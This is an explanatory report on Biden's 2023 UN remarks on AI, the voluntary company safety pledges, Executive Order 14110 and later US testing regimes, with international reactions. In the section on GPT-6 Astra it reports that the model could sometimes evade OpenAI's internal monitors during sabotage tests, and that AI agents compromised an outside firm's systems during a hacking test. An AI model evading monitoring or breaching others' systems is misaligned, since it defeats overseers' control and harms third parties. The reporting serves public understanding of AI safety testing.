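# Biden's 2023 UN speech on AI: "tools of opportunity, not weapons of oppression"

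## The speech and its words about AI

On 19 September 2023, President Joe Biden told the United Nations General Assembly that the world must make sure emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence "are used as tools of opportunity, not as weapons of oppression". His remarks on AI took about a minute of the 27-minute speech and fill seven sentences of the official transcript, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023). He also said that AI should be safe before it reaches the public, that people should govern the technology rather than be governed by it, and that the United States would work with its competitors and through the UN on AI.

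Biden gave the speech at the general debate, the yearly series of speeches by heads of state and ministers at the start of a General Assembly session. UNRIC's *Key facts to know about UN General Assembly* (2026), an explainer from a UN information office, describes it as "not actually a debate", and delegates do not vote. Dickinson (2024) explains in *What to expect at the United Nations general debate* that no discussion follows a speech, though a government that objects has a right of reply. Brazil speaks first by custom and the United States second, as host country. The UN suggests a limit of 15 minutes, which many leaders ignore.

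A speech of this kind can sometimes bind a country. The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of jurists, adopted guiding principles on declarations that a state makes on its own. Under these principles, a head of state has the authority to bind the country, and can do so orally and in a statement addressed to the whole world. The Commission's examples include a September 1974 statement to the General Assembly in which France's foreign minister spoke about ending atmospheric nuclear tests. But the speaker must show a will to be bound, the terms must be "clear and specific", and any doubt about their scope favours the narrower reading. Biden's sentences on AI clearly do not meet these conditions. He described work in progress and an intention to cooperate, and named no act that another government could later demand of the United States. His words were a political commitment and did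 not change American law.

### One minute out of twenty-seven

According to Roll Call's timed transcript, *Remarks* (2023), Biden spoke 3,604 words in 1,642 seconds. The AI passage runs from 8:55 to 9:58 and has about 147 words, roughly 4 per cent of the speech by both time and word count. The Office of the Federal Register filed the remarks under 55 subject headings, one of which covers AI and "other emerging technologies".

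The AI passage was short but prominently placed. Biden had just finished discussing reform of older institutions (the Security Council, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization) and turned to "new challenges", naming AI first, before migration, synthetic drugs and terrorism. The largest subjects came later and got more time. According to the timings in Rev's transcript, *Biden at the 78th Session of the UN General Assembly*, he spent about three minutes on climate change, about two on development and debt, and more than two on Russia's war in Ukraine. The excerpts that the White House released in advance covered cooperation, climate and Ukraine but not AI, so his staff probably did not expect AI to lead the news.

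### The passage, sentence by sentence

Biden began by saying that emerging technologies, including AI, "hold both enormous potential and enormous peril". The Japan Times (2023) reported that he had made a similar pairing in July, when seven companies brought their voluntary safety pledges to the White House. He spoke then of AI's "enormous promise of both risk to our society" and its economy and security, and of "incredible opportunities". At the UN he did not specify the potential or the peril.

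Biden then delivered the line about tools and weapons. Its most important word is "used", because it places the danger in what people do with the technology. "They" in his sentence refers to emerging technologies in general, not to AI alone. Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* (2023) quoted a post from that May in which Biden had already called AI "one of the most powerful tools of our time".

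The third sentence comes closest to stating a policy. Biden said the United States was working with other leaders "to strengthen rules and policies" so that AI technologies would be "safe before they are released to the public". In April, PBS reported, he had said technology companies were responsible for making sure their products were safe "before making them public", but at the UN he spoke of rules and of other governments. He did not say which rules he meant, what "safe" covered, who would check, or what would happen to a product that failed. Biden also gave a much larger aim in the same sentence, to make sure that "we govern this technology, not the other way around, having it govern us". That could refer to machines acting outside anyone's control or, more ordinarily, to a society shaped by its technology because its laws are passed too late.

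Biden said he was committed to working "through this institution and other international bodies" and directly with leaders, "including our competitors", to harness AI for good "while protecting our citizens from its most profound risks". He did not name the competitors. China is the natural reading, but that is an inference. Several minutes later he said he wanted to manage competition with China responsibly and was ready to work with it where progress "hinges on our common efforts", but his example was climate change. He ended the AI passage by saying twice that getting this right would "take all of us".

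Biden proposed no treaty, agency, deadline or new law on AI. He was more specific on other subjects. He called on the Security Council to authorize a security mission to Haiti "now", and he cited a request to Congress for money to expand World Bank lending by $25 billion and a pledge to cut methane emissions by 30 per cent within the decade. Secretary-General António Guterres had told the same hall earlier that morning that some were calling for a new global entity on AI, and Biden neither took up the idea nor rejected it.

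### Three worries, one remedy

The passage combines three largely unrelated worries: people, and especially governments, may use AI to oppress; companies may release products that fail or do damage; and AI may escape human control. The first would be the fault of a ruler who means harm, the second of a careless developer, and the third possibly of no one. Biden offered a single remedy, stronger rules and policies, and tied it to safety before release and to human control. Rules about release do little against oppression, because a police ministry that builds a surveillance system for its own use never releases it to the public, and a system that passes every safety test may still work well for hunting dissidents.

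Biden's phrase "weapons of oppression" seems to fit state surveillance especially well. Near the end of the speech he said that "we cannot turn away from abuses, whether in Xinjiang, Tehran, Darfur" or elsewhere. Xinjiang is the region of China where the authorities have kept the Uyghur minority under mass surveillance, partly with face recognition. Biden did not connect it with his remarks on AI, but a listener easily could. He was right to condemn a use of the technology rather than the technology itself, since the same cameras can help find a lost child or follow a dissident. But his wording gives no way to decide which uses are oppressive. Beijing describes its policy in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism and development, which amounts to claiming safety and opportunity, so it could endorse Biden's sentence without changing anything. Wording that no government can refuse may help diplomats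 bring a rival into negotiations, but it offers almost no guidance on conduct until governments agree on what counts as oppression.

The contrast between tools and weapons fits unintended harm less well. Suppose a bank buys a system that has learned from old lending records to turn down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The bank wanted faster decisions, not to oppress anyone, yet the applicants lose their loans. The system is a tool of opportunity for the bank and a source of injustice for the applicants, but nobody is using it as a weapon. Only Biden's sentence about safety before release could cover this case, and only if "safe" includes "fair", which he left open. His administration knew this kind of problem well. According to a White House statement of May 2023, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Biden had signed an executive order (a president's binding instruction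 to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke) that February telling agencies to root out bias in their use of AI and to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination.

### Transcripts, misquotations and paraphrases

The full texts of the passage differ only in details. The official transcript preserves a stumble, "AA—artificial intelligence", where Biden apparently started to say the abbreviation and changed his mind. The White House added bracketed corrections to several other slips in the speech but did not correct this one. The UN's verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *4th plenary meeting* (2023), omits the stumble and changes "many of you" to "many Member States". News outlets also printed the passage, and Fox Business' *President Biden warns UN to 'make sure' AI does not 'govern us'* quoted nearly all of it.

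| Version | The stumble | What "we govern" | The danger | Biden's own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, official transcript | "AA—" | "this technology" | "risks" | "working at this" |
| UN General Assembly | none | "the technology" | "risk" | "working at this" |
| Roll Call | "A- --" | "this technology" | "risk" | "working at this" |
| Rev | none | "this technology" | "risk" | "working in this" |
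| Fox Business | none | "this technology" | "risk" | "working on this" |

Two of these differences could affect the meaning. Four of the five versions have the singular "its most profound risk", so Biden may well have said that, but the wording isn't enough to conclude that he had a single greatest danger in mind. The other difference is a semicolon in the official transcript, which separates safety before release from the clause about governing the technology and makes them two parallel aims. The UN's version omits the semicolon, so safe release reads as the way people keep control.

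The popular form of the slogan, "tools of opportunity, not weapons of oppression", is not an exact quotation. All five texts have "not as weapons". Omitting the "as" does not change the meaning.

Paraphrase has distorted the speech more. Digital Watch's *Dual nature of AI highlighted by US President Biden at UNGA 2023* (2023) credited Biden with underscoring AI's capacity to revolutionise industries, boost economic growth and address pressing social problems. He said none of that about AI; his most favourable terms were "potential", "opportunity" and "for good". The summary also said he made clear that the United States aims to be "at the forefront" of shaping the rules, which he did not claim. When it quoted his sentence on rules and policies directly, it started at "The United States" and cut the opening words "Together with leaders around the world", so a sentence about joint work became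 one about American work. The same page described technologies "becoming instruments" of oppression, whereas Biden had spoken of people using them as weapons.

The Fox Business article's long quotation was accurate, but its headline made the speech sound more dramatic. The headline presented Biden's description of what the United States and other governments were doing as a warning to the UN, and it focused on the possibility of AI governing people, which took up a few seconds of the speech.

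### The earlier speeches of 2021 and 2022

Biden had drawn the contrast between opportunity and oppression two years earlier, in his first address to the General Assembly as president. He said it was up to everyone to determine whether new technologies would be "a force to empower people or to deepen repression" (Agarwal, 2021, *Full transcript*, ABC News). AI was then one item in a list with biotechnology, quantum computing and 5G. He was also more specific about the danger than in 2023, saying the United States would work with its "democratic partners" so that nobody used these advances "to suppress dissent or target minority communities". *Biden Pushes Technology Goals on International Stage* (Thomas, 2021) described rivalry with China and Russia as the unmistakable backdrop and repressive uses of AI as one of the points in dispute, although the administration avoided presenting its technology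 diplomacy as a response to particular countries.

The next year's speech, *Remarks by President Biden Before the 77th Session of the United Nations* (Biden, 2022), did not mention AI. It came closest when Biden mentioned a trade and technology council with the European Union, set up so that "key technologies" would benefit everyone. He gave that speech ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a subject of everyday politics. He ended his last address, in 2024, with AI, according to the Miller Center's summary of *Address before the 79th United Nations General Assembly* (Biden, 2024).

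In his 2022 speech, Biden said the United States would work with every nation, "including our competitors", on global problems such as climate change. In 2023 he applied that phrase to AI and put it beside the contrast from 2021. The passage no longer mentioned democratic partners or the dissenters and minorities they were supposed to protect. Biden did not explain the change, but it suited his new offer to work with competitors, because a government accused of repression can more easily join talks about "weapons of oppression" in the abstract than a coalition of democracies formed against its own practices.

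## Safe before release: company pledges and legal duties

Biden's phrase "safe before they are released to the public" closely follows a promise that AI companies had made at the White House. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced voluntary safety commitments there. The first heading in the White House fact sheet is "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public". The fact sheet is held in a database of AI policy documents as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House repeated the heading on 12 September, a week before the speech, when eight more companies joined (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI).

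Both fact sheets list the same 20 governments that the administration had consulted about the pledges. The list includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, but not China. Biden was probably referring to these consultations when he said the work was going on "together with leaders around the world".

### The eight pledges

The full text of the July commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has three headings and eight pledges.

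| Heading | What the companies pledged |
|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Red-team their models, with their own staff and with outsiders |
| Safety | 2. Share information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards |
| Security | 3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders |
| Security | 4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses |
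| Trust | 5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, through watermarks or records of origin |
| Trust | 6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and proper uses of significant new models |
| Trust | 7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy |
| Trust | 8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

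Most of what the companies promised about safety before release is in the first of their eight pledges, which covers red-teaming: attacking or misusing a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A tester might ask a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen, then rephrase the request or split it into harmless-looking questions. The company can use the attempts that succeed to retrain the model or add filters. The companies promised to draw on independent experts for this work and to give five areas "significant attention": biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; a model's use of tools, including control of physical systems; its capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. Because they include testing for unfairness, the pledges partly address a question that Biden left open at the UN. None of them mentions governments that use AI for repression.

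The word "before" appears only in the introduction to the full text. In the pledge itself, the companies promise red-teaming "for all major public releases" of new models within scope but set no date by which the tests must end. The commitment is firmer in the fact sheets, where the companies promise testing before release.

The commitments also covered fewer models than the fact sheets suggested. Pledges that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of July 2023, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. No model on the market met that description, so the testing pledge did not cover the chatbots people were already using. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the September round instead covered models more powerful than the pledging company's own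 most advanced model. For a company behind the leaders, such as Cohere, the July wording would have required no tests until one of its models overtook GPT-4. Both versions rank models by overall power, so a small model with unusually strong abilities in biology could fall outside them.

The pledges did not define "safe", set no penalties, and did not require companies to withhold a model that failed its tests. A company could keep all eight pledges and still release a model that its own testers had found dangerous, as long as it reported the tests. Some of this vagueness was reasonable, because the text describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and companies could not promise to pass tests that did not yet exist. But that does not explain why they did not promise to withhold a model that failed by their own standards.

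The administration presented the pledges as temporary. The September fact sheet called them "an important bridge to government action", and the July text said that managing the risks would require new laws and enforcement. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), thought the pledges provided "some measure of accountability" while binding rules were being developed. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, quoted in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

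### The executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, six weeks after the speech, Biden signed the order that both fact sheets had promised. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) turned part of the pledges into a legal duty. The government used the 1950 Defense Production Act to require companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their red-team tests. These tests covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The topics come almost directly from the July list, which also included bias.

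The order used computing power to decide which models the duty covered. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters theoretically capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster running at that speed would reach the main threshold in about eleven and a half days.

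Computing is easy to measure, and a company knows before training whether a model will cross a computing threshold. But the threshold is a poor guide to danger. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, called it "a screen, not a definition of risk", since better algorithms need less computing for the same result and cheap further training can give a finished model new abilities.

The order did not require a licence or government approval, and it set no standard that a model had to meet. Until federal guidance on red-teaming appeared, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run. Through these reports, officials would have learned of a dangerous result that a company preferred to keep quiet, but the order gave them no power to stop the release.

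Alongside the order, the government arranged to test AI models through voluntary agreements with companies. The administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, these agreements allowed the institute to examine the companies' models directly and assess their risks.

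Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new administration, as Mondaq, a legal publisher, noted when he changed course in 2026. The revocation also ended the reporting duty. Nobody undid the pledges, which were supposed to be a bridge to government action and by their own terms last until regulations cover substantially the same issues.

### How far the companies kept their word

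Wang and colleagues examined whether the companies had kept their pledges. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase taken directly from the commitments, and applied them to the 15 companies that joined in 2023 and to Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

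The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3), and Apple came last with 13.3. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0 per cent and the September group 44.6. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect the pledges suited the first group's business better.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. The study gives the average as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results; the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure. The next lowest average was 34.4 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest, 92.2 per cent for watermarks and records of origin, overstates the industry's performance because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically.

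Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered all the risk areas in the first pledge, which is the result most relevant to Biden's sentence. They were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the institute.

These scores measure published evidence, so they may understate what the companies did. Only the sixth pledge obliged them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to explain how it guards its model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that at least one company publicly met each indicator on weights. The scoring was also generous, because it rewarded any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the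 detection of abuse. The scores cannot establish whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour, since some would have tested their models anyway. OpenAI's 83 per cent score reflects public evidence that it acted on its pledges, but does not measure how safe its models were.

### What American law requires in 2026

As of December 2026, federal law does not require companies to have a general-purpose AI model tested or approved before its release, though some products that contain AI, such as medical devices, have their own rules. There is a voluntary system under an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). A developer may ask the government whether a new model is a "covered frontier model", which depends on its hacking abilities. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days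 before other trusted partners receive it. Under the order's express terms, none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

This idea of safety is narrower than the one in the 2023 pledges. The tests concern cyber capabilities, and neither biological weapons nor discrimination affects which models count. The threshold is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order because the director of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, would both help set the standard and decide which models met it, with no outside check on errors.

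The detailed framework is not public either. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and does not clearly define a national security risk. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the text it finalized in August. The text was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) examined the system in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare. Keeping the tests secret can be sensible, since publishing a hacking test would help attackers and let developers train for it. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rules on who takes part and what happens after the tests.

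Conner called the arrangement "de facto" licensing, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it voluntary "in name only". Events in June 2026 support these descriptions. On 12 June the government directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, the German broadcaster DW reported. In the meantime, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to partners vetted by the government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

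So the government can stop a model, at least for a while, but it used export controls, which were made for a different purpose and govern what foreigners may obtain. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions, he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found the legal basis strained, noting that the control category that would have covered model weights belonged to a Biden-era rule the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025. A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that real licensing would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

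Anthropic did not object to the principle. It said the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). That is more than Biden asked of the companies in 2023. Such a process would also fix the main problem with the June episode, in which a company had no published standard to meet.

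State law goes further than federal law on disclosure. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that California and New York had both passed laws on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. California's law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe any role that outside evaluators played. The state enforces the standard each company writes for itself, but does not approve models or set a limit on their risk. It can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

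### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties safeguards to a model's abilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

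OpenAI ran most of the known tests itself. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how experts had the model attack a hardened browser, and it built an attack that broke through the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI then tested its safeguards, and Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published at launch, also describes tests, run with the outside company Gray Swan, of whether hidden instructions in a web page or document could hijack the model.

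The government also reviewed Astra, though little is known about how. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the voluntary review a "productive process", according to AInauten's *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. His remark leaves out which officials examined the model, how long they had and what they found. Such reviews are now common. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to the same testing in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes compulsory review.

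A company can still refuse an outside tester. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before release. A company that agrees to testing may still leave too little time for it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the same institute could not verify the final safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said its own tests with outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix, but the public could not check that claim.

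OpenAI tested Astra under its own framework and the 2023 pledges, which clearly cover a model so far beyond GPT-4. Neither gave an outsider the right to block the release. If Astra counts as a frontier model in California, OpenAI also had to publish its risk assessments and follow its own plan, but the decision to release was still the company's. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, then concluded on 1 September that they were sufficient. The delay showed real restraint and went beyond what the pledges required.

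Reasonable people could have decided otherwise on the same evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. The company said these results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Both points are relevant, but the law set no limit on evasion. The Commerce Department might have blocked the release with another export directive, though the legal basis would have been as doubtful as in June. California's attorney general could have sought a fine afterwards.

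An episode from Astra's development shows that a safety check at release can come too late. During an earlier OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents compromised an outside party's systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the firm that hosts AI models for other developers. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it tightened its controls. Axios, in another *Scoop* (2026), reported that the White House framework has no process for companies to tell the public about such incidents.

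## How governments and the press responded in September 2023

No leader appears to have replied directly to Biden's words on AI, partly because no discussion follows a speech in the general debate. But several leaders did respond to Secretary-General António Guterres, who promised in *World Needs ‘Statesmanship, Not Gamesmanship and Gridlock’, Secretary-General Tells General Assembly* to appoint a High-Level Advisory Body on AI within the month and said it would make recommendations by the end of the year. Singapore, South Korea, Monaco and Slovenia supported the plan, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023), in which the diplomacy-training organisation Diplo surveyed the speeches. Biden had made no comparable proposal on AI, so other governments had little to accept or reject.

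Some later speeches resembled Biden's. On 22 September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans instead of the other way around", as quoted in Digital Watch Observatory's *Imagine world of AI*. He added that the leading nations, "however competitive", had to face the dangers together. Biden had spoken three days earlier about technology governing people and about working with competitors. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had also asked that technology serve humanity rather than the reverse. Netanyahu probably did not take the idea from Biden, since it was common that week and Jewish News' *Netanyahu touts prospects for deals with Saudi Arabia and even the Palestinians* reported that he was repeating arguments from a conversation with Elon Musk earlier that week.

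### How many leaders spoke about AI

The Associated Press counted more than 20 speakers who raised AI in the general debate, compared with three in 2017. Diplo found mentions of AI in 39 speeches, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78*.

Timing probably explains part of the gap. AP's story was in newspapers by 26 September, the day the debate ended, including the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *AI is on the world's mind* (2023), so AP must have finished counting before the last speeches. "More than 20" is also a minimum. Diplo used an AI system on transcripts of the whole debate and had its experts refine the results, which was more likely to catch passing mentions.

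The two organisations also seem to have used different criteria for what counted as a mention of AI. Diplo's country-by-country list has about 40 speakers under AI, but some, such as the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, are there only for remarks on autonomous weapons. AP counted Namibia and East Timor, which Diplo lists only under other digital topics. Diplo's list also omits China, whose vice president spoke one sentence about AI. Neither figure is exact, but even the higher one is only about a fifth of the UN's 193 member states.

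Most of these leaders said little about AI. Diplo calculated that 2.51 per cent of all the words spoken in the debate were about digital technology of any kind. Biden gave about 4 per cent of his speech to AI alone, so his passage, though short, was relatively long for the debate. Netanyahu spent six minutes on AI.

Attention to AI peaked on 22 September, when Netanyahu and the British and Maltese leaders spoke and the UN's daily summary, *Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action*, led with technology. That day Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, called for rules on AI but said it was not an immediate focus for many, and pointed to the 735 million people who suffered from chronic hunger. By the last day, the UN's summary led with climate change.

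### How the press treated the passage

General news coverage of Biden's speech paid little attention to AI. Widakuswara's report for the broadcaster Voice of America, *Biden Rallies Support for Ukraine at UN While Highlighting Global Challenges* (2023), covered Ukraine and the concerns of poorer countries but did not mention AI. Fox News (2023) began with Ukraine, Korea, Iran, China and the climate. In *Biden at the UN*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Brimmer identified development, climate change, China and Ukraine as the four main issues. She wrote that Biden "briefly mentioned" AI, and she placed the remark under development, although he had not connected the two.

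Business and technology outlets paid more attention to the AI passage. Fox Business put AI in its headline and treated the speech as part of the American debate over regulation. Much of its article was about the Senate's AI forum the week before, where Musk had called for a "referee". Latin Post (2023) also ran a story on the AI passage, drawing on the business channel CNBC.

Two reports gave the UN a governing role that Biden had not offered it. CryptoSlate's *Joe Biden addresses UN on international AI regulation* misquoted him by joining his promise to work "through this institution and other international bodies" to the words "to ensure we govern AI, and not the other way around". In the speech, these ideas are in separate sentences, and the one about governing the technology does not mention the UN. UN News' *Biden says ‘when we stand together’, we can tackle any challenge* made a similar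 mistake in a paraphrase, reporting that he said the UN must "govern the benefits and challenges" of emerging technologies.

Even reporters who wrote about AI at the UN that week often paid little attention to Biden. AP's long article on the subject quotes part of one sentence from him. The Washington Times (2023) based its AI story on the day of the speech entirely on Guterres. It said his key message was that leaders should quickly consider creating an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In his official text, Guterres said only that some had called for considering a new body, and he named three possible models without choosing one.

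### What other governments wanted

Guterres's three models would give a new body very different powers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses scientific evidence and leaves decisions to governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites. A government could support "a new entity" with any of these in mind, so governments agreed less than their shared support for the idea suggested.

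Spain went further than Guterres. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said Spain wanted to host the headquarters of "the future" International AI Agency, according to the Spanish text, Government of Spain's *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno en el Debate General* (2023). No government had yet agreed to create one. The English summary, La Moncloa's *78th Session of the United Nations General Assembly* (2023), omits the offer. It quotes Sánchez agreeing with Guterres that multilateral governance of AI was "imperative", a sentence that isn't in the Spanish text and that he may have added as he spoke. South Korea also supported an international organisation under the UN, to discuss and set rules on digital ethics. The Holy See wanted one that would help countries exchange scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes.

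China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for agreeing on a framework, standards and norms for AI. In *Build a Community with a Shared Future for Mankind*, Vice President Han Zheng said the UN should act "with full respect for the governance principles and practices of all countries" (Han, 2023). This condition would allow Beijing to help write global norms while keeping its own use of AI, including surveillance, out of the discussion. Han gave AI a single sentence and did not refer to Biden's passage. Elsewhere in the speech he objected to the use of human rights as a "political tool to interfere in the affairs of other countries", which suggests he would have treated a complaint about "weapons of oppression" as interference.

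Biden and Han both wanted to work through the UN, but Biden also wanted to work through "other international bodies". The difference matters because, as Axios' *UN deadlocked over regulating AI* pointed out, most other forums working on AI governance, including the G7 group of rich democracies and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), exclude China.

Britain offered to host a summit in November. Dowden (2023), in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, said the aim was a common understanding of the most extreme risks, including biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control over machines. He listed the UN, the G7 and the OECD as places where Britain would work with "like-minded allies". Associated Press' *Britain uses UN speech* described his speech as a pitch for British leadership, and he did praise the country's companies,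 universities and industrial history at some length.

Dowden also came closest to discussing American policy. He applauded the leading companies for their voluntary commitments but said they "must not mark their own homework", and that only nation states could reassure the public about the gravest security risks. He said Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, a new government team, could red-team models from outside the companies. This partly answered the question of who would check the models, which Biden had left open. Dowden did not say what should happen if a model failed. He also told leaders not to get trapped in debates about whether AI was a tool for good or ill, because "it will be a tool for both".

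The most concrete legal demands that week concerned lethal autonomous weapons. Antigua and Barbuda called for a binding ban by 2026, and the Holy See wanted negotiations on a treaty and a moratorium in the meantime. Biden used "weapons" as a metaphor in the AI passage of his speech and did not discuss autonomous weapons there.

Other leaders shared Biden's worry about oppression but disagreed about who posed the threat and who faced it. The Philippines wanted a guarantee that nobody would use AI to subvert democracy and freedom, while Venezuela objected to technologies that could "destabilise legitimate governments". A government that treats its critics as a threat to stability could use Venezuela's wording to justify actions that dissidents would call oppression.

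Malta's prime minister, Robert Abela, was the most optimistic. He said that AI's impact could be positive if leaders made the right decisions, and described six pilot projects in areas from health care to traffic management. Digital Watch Observatory lists him under "Existential threat?" because he said it could seem that society had lost control and that technology was in charge, but in context he was describing that fear in order to calm it. He still called for global action and did not use his optimism to argue against international rules. Netanyahu was far more alarmed, but he looked to the leading nations to deal with the dangers and proposed no new UN body.

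### Deadlock at the UN and a debate led from the West

Axios argued that political gridlock since Russia's invasion of Ukraine "virtually eliminates the prospect for action" at the UN, and noted that Biden was the only leader of a permanent Security Council member to attend. It added that the UN had moved to regulate new risks only after catastrophes. Guterres told CNN that the organisation "has no power at all" to bring the superpowers together.

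This is a good argument against expecting an AI agency with powers of inspection, which the United States and China would both have to accept. It is a weaker argument against expecting shared principles, because the veto applies only in the Security Council. The General Assembly can adopt recommendations without it, as it did on AI six months later. Axios also acknowledged that effective rules did not depend on a global agency or treaty, since the European Union was close to finishing its own AI law.

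Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that many efforts at global AI governance were "non-starters" because they would lack support from developing countries or China. He wanted governments to agree on common principles first and then apply them nationally. At a UN event that week, he called the organisation the only body that "brings all of us here".

Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told AP that the discussion had to move beyond a "promise and peril" dichotomy and make access to opportunity central. He did not name Biden, but Biden had used the same pairing when he spoke of "enormous potential and enormous peril". Biden had also spoken of "tools of opportunity" without discussing who would have access to them.

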